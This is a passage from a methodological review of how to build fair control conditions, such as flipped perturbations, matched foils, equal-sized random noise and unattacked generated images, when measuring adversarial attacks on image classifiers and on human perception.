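For generated images, each adversarial picture can be matched with one made from the same prompt and starting noise, but the adversarial search may also move the generator's input into an unusual region. Friedman and Chowers show that a change of region can lower accuracy even without a search for mistakes. They trained classifiers on pictures from one region of a generator's input space and tested them on pictures from other regions, holding the seed constant so that they could follow how each picture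 changed. The pictures did not look drastically different, but accuracy fell as the regions moved apart. It fell by around 10% even when the training images were randomly altered, which usually helps.

To account for the effect of distance, a team can make controls by moving the generator's input as far as the attack did, but in a random direction. The attack's excess failure rate over these controls measures what the search gained by choosing the direction. If the controls stay at the starting point instead, the excess also includes the effect of distance.

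### A sham control tested on people

Elsayed and colleagues used a sham control to test whether images optimised against classifiers also mislead people. Their 38 participants saw each picture for about 63 to 71 milliseconds, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns that cut short visual processing. They then chose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. The brief exposure kept them from being right every time, so small effects could show up.

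The search raised the confidence of ten ImageNet classifiers in the wrong member of the pair. It could change each colour value by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, eight times the usual limit for ImageNet. Participants saw four types of image:

- the ordinary photograph
- the photograph with its adversarial perturbation
- the photograph with the same perturbation flipped top to bottom
- a photograph of something else, such as an airplane, with a perturbation towards one of the two classes on offer

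The flipped perturbation serves as the sham because it has the same values, clusters and amount of fine detail, but no longer lines up with the picture. The researchers also compressed the brightness range of the photographs to leave room for the perturbations. They did the same to the ordinary photographs so that this step would not introduce a difference between the images.

They tested the sham on two classifiers that were not used in the search. The table gives the failure rates, calculated from the reported accuracies, and the number of people who were less accurate on the adversarial images than on the flipped ones.

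| Classes | ResNet-50: adversarial / flipped | Inception V3: adversarial / flipped | People less accurate on adversarial than flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or dog | 91% / 7% | 94% / 5% | 22 of 35 |
| Spider or snake | 91% / 9% | 93% / 8% | 16 of 24 |
| Broccoli or cabbage | 87% / 15% | 83% / 6% | 23 of 32 |

These classifiers' failure rates are 72 to 89 points higher with the adversarial perturbation than with the sham, so the strength of the perturbation explains very little of its effect. The adversarial rates are high partly because Elsayed and colleagues kept only images that had fooled all ten classifiers in the search, which means those ten have a failure rate of 100% by construction. Since classifiers share many mistakes, perturbations chosen this way are also more likely than average to fool an eleventh.

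The effect on people was much smaller. Averaged over all trials, they were less accurate on adversarial images than on flipped ones. The difference was clear for the pets and vegetables (p < 0.001) and marginal for spiders and snakes (p = 0.05). Veerabadran and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the original experiment, later pooled the three groups and estimated the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points. This interval may be too narrow, because it appears to treat the 91 results in the table as independent, although they came from 38 people.

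The airplane pictures tested another explanation, that perturbations only make images harder to see. Neither answer was right for these pictures, so a loss of quality gave people no reason to prefer one class over the other. In all three groups, people chose the perturbation's target class more often than chance.

A flipped pattern can still be an imperfect match. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that their perturbations often disrupted the edges of objects, which a flipped one would tend to miss. Some of the difference in error rates could therefore come from covering up useful parts of the picture, which an unoptimised smudge in the same place might also do. Veerabadran and colleagues found some support for this when they gave 50 people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. They misclassified 13.5% of adversarial images and 8.9% of flipped ones. The 4.6-point gap suggests that some of the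 adversarial images had become less valid examples of their class, but it doesn't show how much of the original effect came from obscured detail, since the people and viewing conditions were different.

They then used smaller perturbations, of 2 to 16 on the same scale, and a stricter sham. Because the tops and bottoms of photographs tend to differ, with sky above and ground below, they flipped the pattern left to right instead of top to bottom. Almost 400 people saw the adversarial and sham versions side by side, without a time limit, and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. People chose the adversarial version about 55% to 57% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. The match was still imperfect because the adversarial versions looked more distorted, even though the perturbations had identical statistics. In a further experiment, they found that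 perceived distortion did not explain people's choices.

### When the wrong answers serve as the control

In some experiments, the comparison depends on which answers participants can choose from. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, studied patterns that look meaningless to people but a classifier confidently names as objects. They asked participants to guess the classifier's label from a list that also contained other labels, known as foils. The foils act as a control because agreement with the classifier is evidence only to the extent that people prefer its label to a fair alternative.

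In the first experiment, 200 people saw 48 patterns, each with the classifier's label and one foil drawn at random from the labels of the other patterns. They chose the classifier's label 74% of the time, whereas guessing would give 50%. Zhou and Firestone recognised that random foils might be too easy. Someone could pick "bagel" over "pinwheel" for an orange-yellow blob just because bagels are that colour. In a second experiment, Zhou and Firestone used the classifier's second choice as the foil, which for this blob was "pretzel". They reported that 91% of people still chose the classifier's first choice more often than not.

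Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that way of counting and calculated the average agreement instead, which was 62% in the second experiment. By this measure, better foils had cut the margin over chance from 24 percentage points to 12. In a third experiment, where people chose among all 48 labels, Zhou and Firestone had reported that 88% of participants agreed with the classifier more often than chance. This figure included everyone who matched the classifier's label on at least 2 of the 48 patterns, and half of those who matched it once. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of participants would have met this standard by guessing at random. The average agreement was 10%, compared with 2% expected from guessing.

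*An Adversarial (re)Analysis of Zhou/Firestone 2019*, a blog post based on the released data, counted only people whose individual results were distinguishable from chance, which lowered the share in the second experiment from 91% to 31%. But this count can understate how many people have a preference. A person needs about 32 matches out of 48 to be counted, and if everyone had a true agreement rate of 62%, only about 28% would reach that threshold. The low share could therefore reflect a modest preference that nearly everyone has. Average agreement is more informative because it doesn't reduce each person's result to a pass or a fail.

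Dujmović and colleagues then tested how the choice of foils affected agreement. They showed 200 people ten of the patterns, each with the classifier's label and three foils. Half of the participants saw random foils, and the other half saw competing foils, which the researchers had picked because they shared visible features with the pattern. For an orange curve that the classifier called a volcano, the competing foils were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. Participants agreed with the classifier 49.8% of the time with random foils and 28.5% of the time with competing ones, when guessing would give 25%. Only the foils differed between the groups, so most of the agreement above chance depended on them.

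This is strong evidence that people were using general features such as colour and shape. It is less clear that 28.5% is the fairer figure. Agreement is easier with random foils than with foils picked to compete, and the researchers chose the competing foils by their own judgement. In a later experiment, they based the competing foils on what 20 other people had said the patterns looked like, and agreement fell below chance. That resembles filtering controls on the target's answers, since the participants would probably find the same descriptions attractive.

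The classifier's second choice avoids this problem because it involves no human judgement. But Dujmović and colleagues reply that the classifier was more than 99% confident in its first choice, so its second choice is not necessarily the hardest alternative for a person. They also show that the result depends on the patterns. People matched the classifier no more often than chance on images resembling television static that the researchers had made.

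A matched control would settle part of this dispute without requiring an ideal foil. Researchers could rerun the program that evolved the patterns, selecting at random instead of by the classifier's confidence, and show the resulting unoptimised patterns to a new group of people with the same four labels. If people chose "volcano" for an unoptimised orange curve as often as for the adversarial one, the label's appeal would be unrelated to the optimisation.

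Veerabadran and colleagues used a method that needs no foil labels. They perturbed the same photograph towards two different classes and showed people both versions. In some blocks of trials they asked which version looked more like the first class, and in others which looked more like the second. Both images came from the same kind of search, so a general preference for the more distorted image could not favour the right answer to both questions. People chose the image that matched the question about 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With the smallest perturbations they did so on 52% of trials, compared with 85.3% for a classifier not used in the search.

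## Random noise as the control for small perturbations

The usual control for attacks that change a photograph only slightly is random noise of comparable strength. Classifiers also make mistakes on noisy images, and do so more often than people. A small adversarial perturbation may therefore reveal nothing about a classifier beyond what its error rate on noisy images already shows.

Some researchers measure the error rate under strong noise and use it to calculate how far away the nearest misclassified image should be. Others add noise of the same size as the attack and count how often the classifier fails. The two methods appear to give opposite answers. The main experiments date from 2019 to 2023 and use classifier designs from 2016 or earlier, so the failure rates may not apply to current models.

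### Why a coordinated change does more than a random one

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, illustrate the mechanism with a toy problem. Each square image contains one line, either vertical or horizontal. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a if the line is vertical, and darker by a if it is horizontal. A linear classifier can classify these images without error by ignoring the line and adding up the brightness of all the pixels. But an attacker can change its answer by darkening every pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than a.

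Suppose the image has 50 by 50 pixels and the attacker changes each pixel by a = 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. The 2,500 changes all push the sum in the same direction, and together they lower it by 5. Independent random changes mostly cancel out, so if each has a standard deviation of σ, their sum has a standard deviation of only 50σ. σ must reach about 0.043, which is 21 times the attacker's change to each pixel, before the classifier fails on 1% of noisy copies.

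Fawzi and colleagues show that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed to change the classifier's answer is larger than the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor proportional to the square root of the number of pixels. They also show that a more flexible classifier can be more robust to adversarial perturbations. On images of 2 by 2 pixels, a quadratic classifier that detects the direction of a line changes its answer only after a clearly visible change to the image.

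### From an error rate to a distance

Ford and colleagues turn this idea into a prediction. They add Gaussian noise to a clean image x₀, changing every colour value independently by a normally distributed amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They assume that the noise doesn't change the correct label. Let μ be the classifier's error rate on the noisy copies of x₀, and let d be the distance from x₀ to the nearest image that the classifier gets wrong. The distance between two images is the square root of the sum of the squared differences in their colour values.

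A linear classifier with two classes has a flat boundary, and every image on the far side of it is an error. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so

μ = P(σZ > d) = Φ(−d/σ),

where Z is a standard normal variable and Φ(t) is the probability that Z is less than t. Solving for d gives

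d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

In their example, a linear classifier fails on 1% of noisy images when σ is 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 2.33σ, or 0.23, from the clean image. The number of dimensions, n, doesn't affect this distance, but it does affect the length of the noise, which is typically close to σ√n. In three dimensions that length is about 0.17. An image from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so the same noise has a length of about 5.54. A typical noisy copy is then about 24 times as far from the clean image as the nearest error is.

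For an ImageNet input with 150,528 values, the noise would have a length of about 39, and the nearest error would be 167 times closer to the clean image than the noisy image is. Even for the simplest kind of classifier, a modest error rate in visible noise therefore implies an error so close to the clean image that people would hardly notice the difference.

### How well the prediction fits neural networks

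Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues compared the linear prediction with measurements. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the classifier failed on 1% of noisy copies. They then used Projected Gradient Descent to look for the nearest error, up to a distance of 1. Their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers included some with ordinary training, some trained on noisy images, and a CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial images. Most results were close to the prediction, but the plotted values were medians for groups of 50 images, so single images may fit less well.

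For one CIFAR-10 image, noise with σ = 0.05 caused errors about 1.7% of the time. The formula predicts a distance of 0.11 to the nearest error, and the search found one at 0.12. The researchers also averaged many of the noisy copies that the classifier got wrong. Each copy was about 2.8 from the clean image, but their average was only 0.33 away, and the classifier still got it wrong. Averaging cancels most of the differences between the copies, leaving the small shift towards the boundary that they share.

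A photograph of a panda shows how the prediction can mislead. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246, and a search for that label found one at 0.189. But a search for any wrong label found an error at 0.024, where the classifier labelled the image "indri", a kind of lemur. If the boundary with "indri" were flat, about 38% of noisy copies would cross it. A fair prediction therefore has to count errors with any wrong label, and it can still fail where the boundary is curved.

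The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial images deviated most. Its nearest errors were farther away than its performance in noise predicted, so this training gave it some extra protection against the search.

For ordinarily trained classifiers, the error rate in noise is a good guide to how close the nearest error is, but it is a poor guide for some classifiers trained to resist attacks. One such classifier of handwritten digits resists small perturbations, but its accuracy in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary classifier. This is probably because it learned to treat each pixel as either black or white, which removes small changes but not large ones.

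### A bound that applies to every classifier

Ford and colleagues also use a theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, that makes no assumption about the shape of the boundary. Let m be the median distance from a noisy copy of x₀ to the nearest error. If the error rate μ is below 50%, then

m ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ).

If μ is 50% or more, m is zero, because at least half of the noisy copies are already errors.

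The bound comes from enlarging the set of all errors to include every image within a distance t of an error. According to the theorem, a noisy copy falls in the enlarged set with a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + t/σ). The enlarged set grows most slowly when the boundary is flat. Setting the minimum probability to one half and solving for t gives the bound. For any classifier with an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies must be within 0.23 of an error.

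The theorem is about noisy images, not clean ones. A classifier could in principle make no errors near any clean photograph and still make many farther away. The claim that clean photographs have errors nearby therefore depends on the measurements in the previous section.

Ford and colleagues measured the median distance m for five classifiers and found it close to the maximum the bound allows. Such classifiers can't become much more resistant to small perturbations of noisy images unless their error rate in noise falls, possibly by a lot. For noise with σ = 0.6, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for m to exceed 5.

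### Noise of the same size as the attack

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, compared attacks with noise of the same size. They divided CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and a set of German traffic signs into two-class problems, such as aeroplane versus cat, and trained a small network on each. They also tested two existing ImageNet classifiers.

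For each image that a network classified correctly, the researchers computed the gradient once and moved the image in that direction until the network changed its answer or the distance reached 5. If the answer changed, the image counted as attackable, and the distance was its attack size. They then added 2,000 random perturbations of up to that size to the image, one at a time. In so many dimensions, nearly all of these perturbations are close to the maximum length. For both the two-class problems and ImageNet, they repeated this with noise 2, 5 and 10 times as large.

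The table shows the share of attackable images for which at least one of the 2,000 random perturbations changed the answer. For the first three collections, the figures are medians over several two-class problems, measured on test images. The medians for equal-sized noise are calculated from the results for each problem.

| | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | Traffic signs | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
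|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable images, as a share of those classified correctly | 90.0% | 53.0% | 77.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Changed by noise of equal size | 0.06% | 0% | 0% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Changed by noise 2 times as large | 0.17% | 0.09% | 0.36% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Changed by noise 5 times as large | 2.6% | 13.4% | 5.1% | almost 0% | almost 0% |
| Changed by noise 10 times as large | 40.6% | 57.4% | 36.1% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

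The attack succeeds on 100% of attackable images by construction. Random noise of the same size changed the answer on no more than 0.26% of them in any of the 45 CIFAR-10 problems, even with 2,000 tries per image. So nearly all of the attack's effect at that size comes from its direction. If the 52% failure rate in the invented example had come from a small-perturbation attack, k would probably have stayed near the ordinary 5% with noise of equal size as the control, and nearly all of the 47-point rise would have counted as excess.

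The rates for the largest noise look high partly because an image counts as changed if the network misclassifies even one of its 2,000 noisy copies. One cat picture and one aeroplane picture both counted as changed, though the network misclassified 83 copies of the cat (4.15%) and 4 of the aeroplane (0.2%).

The largest noise is also a poor match for the attack in another way. One perturbation of the cat changed a colour value by 1.83, although valid values run only from 0 to 1. The network received the out-of-range values without clipping, so some of these failures may come from values that an ordinary image file could not contain.

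Sutton and colleagues explain the low rates with another result about flat boundaries. If the boundary is at a distance ε and the noise comes uniformly from a ball of radius δ, which is at least ε, the chance of crossing the boundary is at most

½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2).

If the boundary is flat and the nearest error is at the attack size ε, random noise twice as large as ε causes an error on a CIFAR-10 image with a probability of at most about 10⁻¹⁹². For noise ten times as large as ε, the limit is about 10⁻⁷, so 2,000 tries would have at most a 0.02% chance of producing a single error. The measured error rate was 40.6%, so for many images the attack size must have overstated the distance to the nearest error, or the boundary was not flat. The first is likely because the attack followed only one gradient direction.

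### Why both results hold

The formula that Ford and colleagues use also predicts that equal-sized noise will almost never cause an error. Noise as long as the distance d to the nearest error has a standard deviation of σ = d/√n, so the formula gives an error rate of Φ(−√n). For CIFAR-10 that is Φ(−55.4), which is too small for any experiment to produce an error. To cause errors 1% of the time, noise must be about 24 times as long as d on CIFAR-10 and 167 times as long on ImageNet. This helps explain why noise ten times the attack size had so little effect on the ImageNet classifiers.

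The formula also applies to the cat and aeroplane pictures. The noise on the cat had a length of 19.41, so σ was about 0.35. With an error rate of 4.15%, the formula puts the nearest error at a distance of about 0.61, whereas the one-step attack needed 1.94. For the aeroplane, the formula gives 0.20 and the attack needed 0.39. These estimates assume a flat boundary, but they suggest that both pictures had closer errors than the attack found.

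Ford and colleagues use errors in strong noise to predict the distance to the nearest error, while Sutton and colleagues measure how often weak noise reaches an error. With thousands of dimensions, random noise can almost always miss an error even when it is very close.

An attack that causes far more errors than noise of the same size is weak evidence of anything unusual about a classifier, since even a linear classifier would show the same gap. To find out whether an attack has revealed more than ordinary errors in noise, a team can compare the distance to the nearest error it finds with the distance that the formula predicts. An error much closer than predicted would be a weakness that the error rate in noise did not reveal.

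A good result in noise gives little reassurance. If a classifier makes no errors on 2,000 noisy copies of an image, its true error rate in that noise could still be about 0.15%. At σ = 0.1, by the formula, the nearest error would then be 0.30 from the original image, far closer than the noisy copies are.

Sutton and colleagues find that a gap between the classes can make this problem worse. In one of their mathematical models, two classes lie on either side of a flat boundary. If the classes touch, the share of random perturbations that cause errors levels off above zero as the number of dimensions grows. If a fixed gap separates them, that share falls exponentially towards zero, but most images are still close enough to the boundary for a small attack to succeed.

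### Noise in training and in tests of defences

If errors on noisy images and adversarial errors are related, training on noisy images should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that this training moderately improved resistance to attacks but did not eliminate errors on noisy images. A CIFAR-10 classifier trained with noise at σ = 0.15 correctly classified 99.9% of its noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

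Sutton and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. In their strongest test of training noise drawn separately for each colour value, median accuracy across nine CIFAR-10 problems fell from 95.8% to 84.0%, while the median share of attackable images rose from 90.0% to 97.1%. But they count an image as attackable if any attack succeeds within a distance of 5. If training moved an image's nearest error from 0.2 to 0.8, the image would be harder to attack but would still count as attackable. The average size of successful attacks seemed to grow with the amount of training noise, but they caution that this may be because the less accurate classifiers already got the most easily attacked images wrong, which removed those images from the test.

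Noise can also expose defences that only appear to work. Some defences disrupt the gradients that attackers use to search for errors, so the attack fails even though the errors remain. A noise test doesn't use gradients, so disrupting them doesn't affect it. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences of this kind, including JPEG compression and pixel deflection, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. But a defence that fails this test may still offer some protection, as the digit classifier shows.

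Noise tests also show why controls and adversarial images need the same file format. An ImageNet classifier trained on noise had 57% accuracy when the researchers added the strongest Gaussian noise in memory. On the public version of the same test, which uses JPEG files, compression that people can hardly see reduced its accuracy to 10%.

Accuracy in noise is also a poor predictor of accuracy under other kinds of image damage. The CIFAR-10 classifier trained on adversarial images did well in noise, but its accuracy was 55.3% when the researchers sharply reduced the contrast of the images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary classifier.

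### Attacks that stay within the data

An adversarial perturbation may also work because it produces a kind of image that the classifier never saw in training. This is hard to test with photographs, because nobody can define exactly which images could have been photographs. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, avoided the problem by making their own images. Their program turns 1,200 random numbers into a curve and draws it in a 60-by-60-pixel image. The classifier must decide whether the curve crosses itself, which the program can compute from the points on the curve.

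Kindermans and Staats trained a ResNet-34, a standard image classifier, on 66 million of these images, about 55 times as many as in ImageNet. It reached 98.75% accuracy on new images. They then attacked it in two ways. The first attack changed the pixels directly, as most attacks do. The second followed the gradient back through the drawing program and changed the 1,200 numbers, so it could produce only curves that the program could have drawn. Researchers call the set of all such images the data manifold and this kind of attack an on-manifold attack. After each on-manifold attack, they recomputed the right answer in case the curve had gained or lost a crossing.

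| Classifier | Test | Accuracy | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | No attack | 98.75% | 1.25% |
| Ordinary training | Most effective on-manifold attack | 94.8% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary training | Pixel attack | 12.86% | 87.14% |
| Trained on noisy images | Same pixel attack | 92.84% | 7.16% |

The on-manifold attack added about 4 points to the failure rate, while the pixel attack added about 86. The two were not compared at equal size, because one attack limits how much the 1,200 numbers can change and the other limits how much the pixels can change. However, the researchers tried nine sizes of on-manifold attack, the largest 256 times the smallest, and the table shows the most damaging one. Larger changes often altered the right answer or made the curve easier to classify. A control that made random changes of the same size to the 1,200 numbers would have helped here too,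 by showing how many of the 4 points came from the search.

Kindermans and Staats also asked whether the mistakes were on difficult images. They estimated how much each curve's numbers had to change before the right answer changed. They guided this search with a second classifier, trained on a different family of curves to make it less likely to share the first one's mistakes. About 6% of all curves were within the smallest tested distance of a change in the right answer, compared with 53% of the curves the first classifier got wrong without an attack. Many of these had a crossing that was hard to see.

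The errors from the on-manifold attack were also closer to the true boundary than typical curves, but not as close as the ordinary mistakes. The pixel attack worked on almost any curve, including those with an obvious crossing.

Kindermans and Staats then trained a classifier on images with Gaussian noise at σ = 0.08. This noise has a typical length of 4.8, 32 times that of the pixel attack, so the attacked images were now well within the range covered by training. The attack's failure rate fell from 87.14% to 7.16%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves. They conclude that leaving the data manifold explains 92% of the successful attacks. That figure may be too high, because training on noise could also have made the classifier more resistant for other reasons.

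The direction of a perturbation still mattered after this training. The pixel attack caused many more errors than Gaussian noise of the same length, even though the two kinds of image were equally likely under the training noise. An image can therefore be within the training distribution even though random sampling would almost never produce it.

Noise training protected the classifier less when the researchers doubled the width and height of the images. An attack that changed each pixel by as much as before reduced the noise-trained classifier's accuracy to 88.52%. The on-manifold attack became even less effective, lowering the ordinary classifier's accuracy from 99.59% to 98.62%.

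Kindermans and Staats expect noise training to protect less well on real photographs, which are scarcer and often have ambiguous labels. An on-manifold attack on photographs also needs a substitute for the drawing program. Stutz, Hein and Schiele used image generators for this in 2019, but a generator only approximates the real data, so its flaws may also cause some of the classifier's mistakes.

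## Controls for generated and searched images

An attack that alters a photograph leaves the original available for testing. There is no clean original when an attack generates a picture from a list of random numbers and a class name or text prompt, because no picture exists until the generator finishes.

The natural control is the picture that the same generator makes from the same prompt and random numbers without the attack. The classifier's error rate on many such pictures is k. Some of these errors occur because the generator produced a picture of the wrong thing, and others because the classifier misclassified a correct picture. Both kinds also occur among the attack's pictures, but an attack can make the first kind more common, so people need to label both sets.

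### Mistakes by construction

Song and colleagues report success rates of 86.6% and 88.8% against two classifiers of handwritten digits. These are the shares of pictures on which the majority of human labelers saw the intended digit, so they measure label validity rather than how often the classifier fails. The program draws random numbers for the generator, adjusts them for a fixed number of steps and checks the classifier's answer. If the answer is correct, it repeats the process with new random numbers until the classifier makes a mistake, so the classifier fails on 100% of the pictures that people label.

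Both classifiers had certified defences, which prove for many images that no small change can cause a mistake. The paper compares its success rates with the certified limits of 35.0% and 5.8% on perturbation attacks. These limits are percentages of all images, whereas the success rates count only images that had already fooled the classifier. Two classifiers could both have a success rate of 88.8% even if the program needed 2 restarts per mistake for one and 200 for the other.

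An attacker who did no optimisation could also score well on this measure. If a classifier fails on 2% of plain generated digits, the attacker could collect 1,000 mistakes by drawing about 50,000 digits at random, and the success rate would again be the share of these on which people saw the intended digit. To calculate the excess, we would need to know how often the search reached a mistake from random starting points, and how often the classifier failed on the plain pictures from those same points.

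This control would have taken almost no extra work for the digits. Song and colleagues had set the weight of their third loss, which is based on a separate classifier, to zero, and their second loss stays at zero until one of the random numbers moves more than 0.1 from its starting value. Without the adversarial loss, nothing would move, so the control would be the generator's first picture. The choice of which losses to turn off would matter only for house numbers and faces, where the third loss had a weight of 100.

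The paper gives no classifier error rate for plain generated images. Its theoretical explanation assumes the classifier labels all of them correctly, which amounts to setting k to zero. One table has a row labelled "No attack", but the target classifier's accuracy there is 98.4%, the same as its accuracy on the original digits, so the row appears to describe real images.

The same table gives more useful figures for five other classifiers, which the search did not target. Song and colleagues took the pictures that had fooled the target, removed those that people rejected, and tested the five classifiers on the rest. The three without certified defences failed on 4.9% to 7.3% of the pictures, compared with less than 1% in the no-attack row. The two certified classifiers failed on 15.7% and 22.9%, compared with 1.8% and 4.2%. These are real failure rates, but without k one can't tell how much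 of the rise came from the search and how much from generated digits being unfamiliar. Plain digits were probably easy for the first three classifiers, since these classifiers got over 90% of even the adversarial digits right.

A test of whether people could spot the attack also lacked a control for the generator. When shown an adversarial digit beside a real one, people identified the adversarial one 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other. They may have noticed the effect of the search or only the generator's style. Pairing real digits with digits generated without the search would have distinguished these explanations.

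### Diffusion attacks with the guidance off

Newer attacks mostly use diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps until a picture appears. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, add a nudge towards a wrong class after each step:

x*ₜ₋₁ = xₜ₋₁ + σₜ² · s · ∇ log f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁).

Here xₜ₋₁ is the partly cleaned picture, σₜ is the amount of randomness at that step, yₐ is the wrong class, f(yₐ | xₜ₋₁) is the classifier's confidence in that class, and s is the strength of the nudge. After each complete picture, the attack also adjusts the starting noise and tries again, up to 5 times for ImageNet. Setting both the nudge and the noise adjustment to zero leaves the ordinary generator.

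The sampler that Dai and colleagues used for ImageNet can produce the same picture every time from the same starting noise, so saving that noise is enough to make an exact pair. Their sampler for handwritten digits also adds fresh noise at each step, which a team would have to save too.

Dai and colleagues ran their generator with the attack off, but only to compare image quality. They report that the attack succeeds 99.8% of the time against ResNet-50, but give no error rate for images generated without the attack. The "Clean" column in their tables means that the classifier has no defence, not that the images are unattacked.

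Another of their results gives a rough upper limit on k. They applied AutoAttack to plain pictures from the same generator, and it succeeded 56.2% of the time against a ResNet-50 trained on adversarial images, compared with 92.4% for AdvDiff. Pictures that the classifier already got wrong would normally stay wrong under AutoAttack, so if the success rates count every picture, k is at most about 56% for this classifier and AdvDiff's excess is at least 36 points. If the rates leave out the pictures already classified wrongly, they can't be used to estimate k.

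Some apparent successes were also pictures of the target class. The classifier labels such a picture correctly, but it still counts as a successful attack. Dai and colleagues asked 20 people to pick out digits that had turned into another digit. The participants chose 10.2% of AdvDiff's digits and 42.5% of those made with Song and colleagues' older method. In a similar attack, Song and colleagues' own labellers disagreed with the intended digit only about 15% of the time, so this problem seems to vary a lot with the setup and the question people are asked.

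As a control, Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues report that ResNet-50, with no attack, misclassified 28% of the pictures generated from the 466 class names they kept. They then ran four attacks on ResNet-50 with the same version of Stable Diffusion and the same names. Besides AdvDiff and their own VENOM, they tested SD-NAE, which alters the numerical form of the text prompt, and AdvDiffuser, which applies Projected Gradient Descent while the picture forms. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

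| Attack | Failure rate | Excess over the 28% control rate | Share of otherwise correct pictures spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffuser | 31.4% | 3 points | 5% |
| SD-NAE | 55.2% | 27 points | 38% |
| AdvDiff | 98.8% | 71 points | 98% |
| VENOM | 99.2% | 71 points | 99% |

The control hardly changes the assessment of the two strongest attacks, which made ResNet-50 misclassify nearly every image it would otherwise have got right. AdvDiffuser's success rate of 31.4%, however, is only 3 percentage points above the rate with no attack, so the control completely changes the assessment of that attack.

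The failure rates here may overstate how well the two weaker attacks work. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues found that nearly half of the pictures from SD-NAE and AdvDiffuser were invalid. If exactly half of SD-NAE's pictures no longer showed their class and all of those counted as failures, ResNet-50 would have failed on only about 10% of the valid ones. That is below the control rate, although some of the control pictures may be invalid too.

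The success rule could have the opposite effect. The 28% includes every wrong answer, but these attacks usually target a particular one. If only the attacker's chosen class counts as a success, the control should be scored the same way. A classifier would rarely assign that class to plain pictures by chance, so k would be far below 28% and nearly all of AdvDiffuser's 31.4% could be excess.

Filtering the class names lowers the 28%, but this is less of a problem for this comparison because Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues applied the filter to both the attacks and the control. The excess is a fair estimate for the remaining names, provided they measured the 28% on different pictures from those they used for the filter.

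To measure how much each attack altered a picture, the researchers generated reference pictures without the attack. They could also have run ResNet-50 on both versions to see which mistakes the attack caused, which would have happened anyway and which it corrected. This would be particularly informative for VENOM because it switches its guidance off whenever the unfinished picture is already classified as the target class. Some of its adversarial pictures may therefore have needed very little optimisation.

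### A control rate belongs to one classifier and one generator

Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues also showed VENOM's pictures to classifiers that it had not targeted. A vision transformer, a newer type of network than ResNet-50, failed on 35.0% of them. The researchers give no control rate for any classifier except ResNet-50, so the attack's share of those failures is unknown. If the transformer also failed on 28% of the plain pictures, for example, the attack would account for only 7 points. The researchers attribute the higher transfer rates of rival attacks to invalid pictures, but VENOM's own transfer rates could also consist largely of ordinary mistakes on generated images.

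When VENOM altered existing photographs instead of generating new pictures, the same transformer failed on only 17.2% of them. This is consistent with many of the failures on generated pictures having little to do with the attack, although starting from photographs may also have changed how well the attack transferred.

Results also depend on the generator. Dai and colleagues used a generator that takes ImageNet classes directly, and their AdvDiff images made to fool ResNet-50 also fooled a vision transformer 17.8% of the time. Kuurila-Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion with text prompts, and the rate was 42.5%. Ambiguous class names may explain part of the gap. The 28% from Stable Diffusion is therefore a poor substitute for the missing control in the original AdvDiff experiments.

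### Training a generator on attacked images

An attack can also happen before anyone generates a picture. Beerens, Higham and Higham (2024), in *Deceptive Diffusion*, applied a gradient attack to the 60,000 training images in a standard collection of handwritten digits, and their classifier misclassified 51,918 of the altered images. They trained a diffusion model on these altered digits, keeping the original labels, and then used it to generate 100 pictures of each digit. The classifier misclassified 93.6% of the new pictures, even though the model generated them without any search.

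Beerens and colleagues then varied the share of training digits that they replaced with attacked versions. At shares of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, the classifier failed on 16.8%, 35.4%, 53.8% and 72.8% of the generated digits. The attack was the same at every share, so the differences in failure rate don't reflect weaker or stronger attacks.

The experiment also has a zero-attack condition, in which the diffusion model was trained on the original digits. The classifier identified 99.5% of that model's pictures as the intended digit, so k is 0.5% and the excess for the fully attacked model is about 93 points. The classifier's error rate on real test digits was 0.98%, so the plain generated digits were no harder to classify than real ones.

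This control is close but not exact, because its training set included the 8,082 digits that resisted the attack. Beerens and colleagues also trained a model on the unaltered versions of only the other 51,918 digits. That model is a better match, but they show its result in a graph without stating the number.

The control also helps explain the intermediate rates. If 20% of the pictures came from the fully attacked model and the rest from the clean one, the expected failure rate would be 0.8 × 0.5% + 0.2 × 93.6%, or 19.1%. With shares of 40%, 60% and 80%, it would be 37.7%, 56.4% and 75.0%. The measured rates are all 2 to 3 points lower, so the partly attacked models behaved almost like simple mixtures of the clean and fully attacked models.

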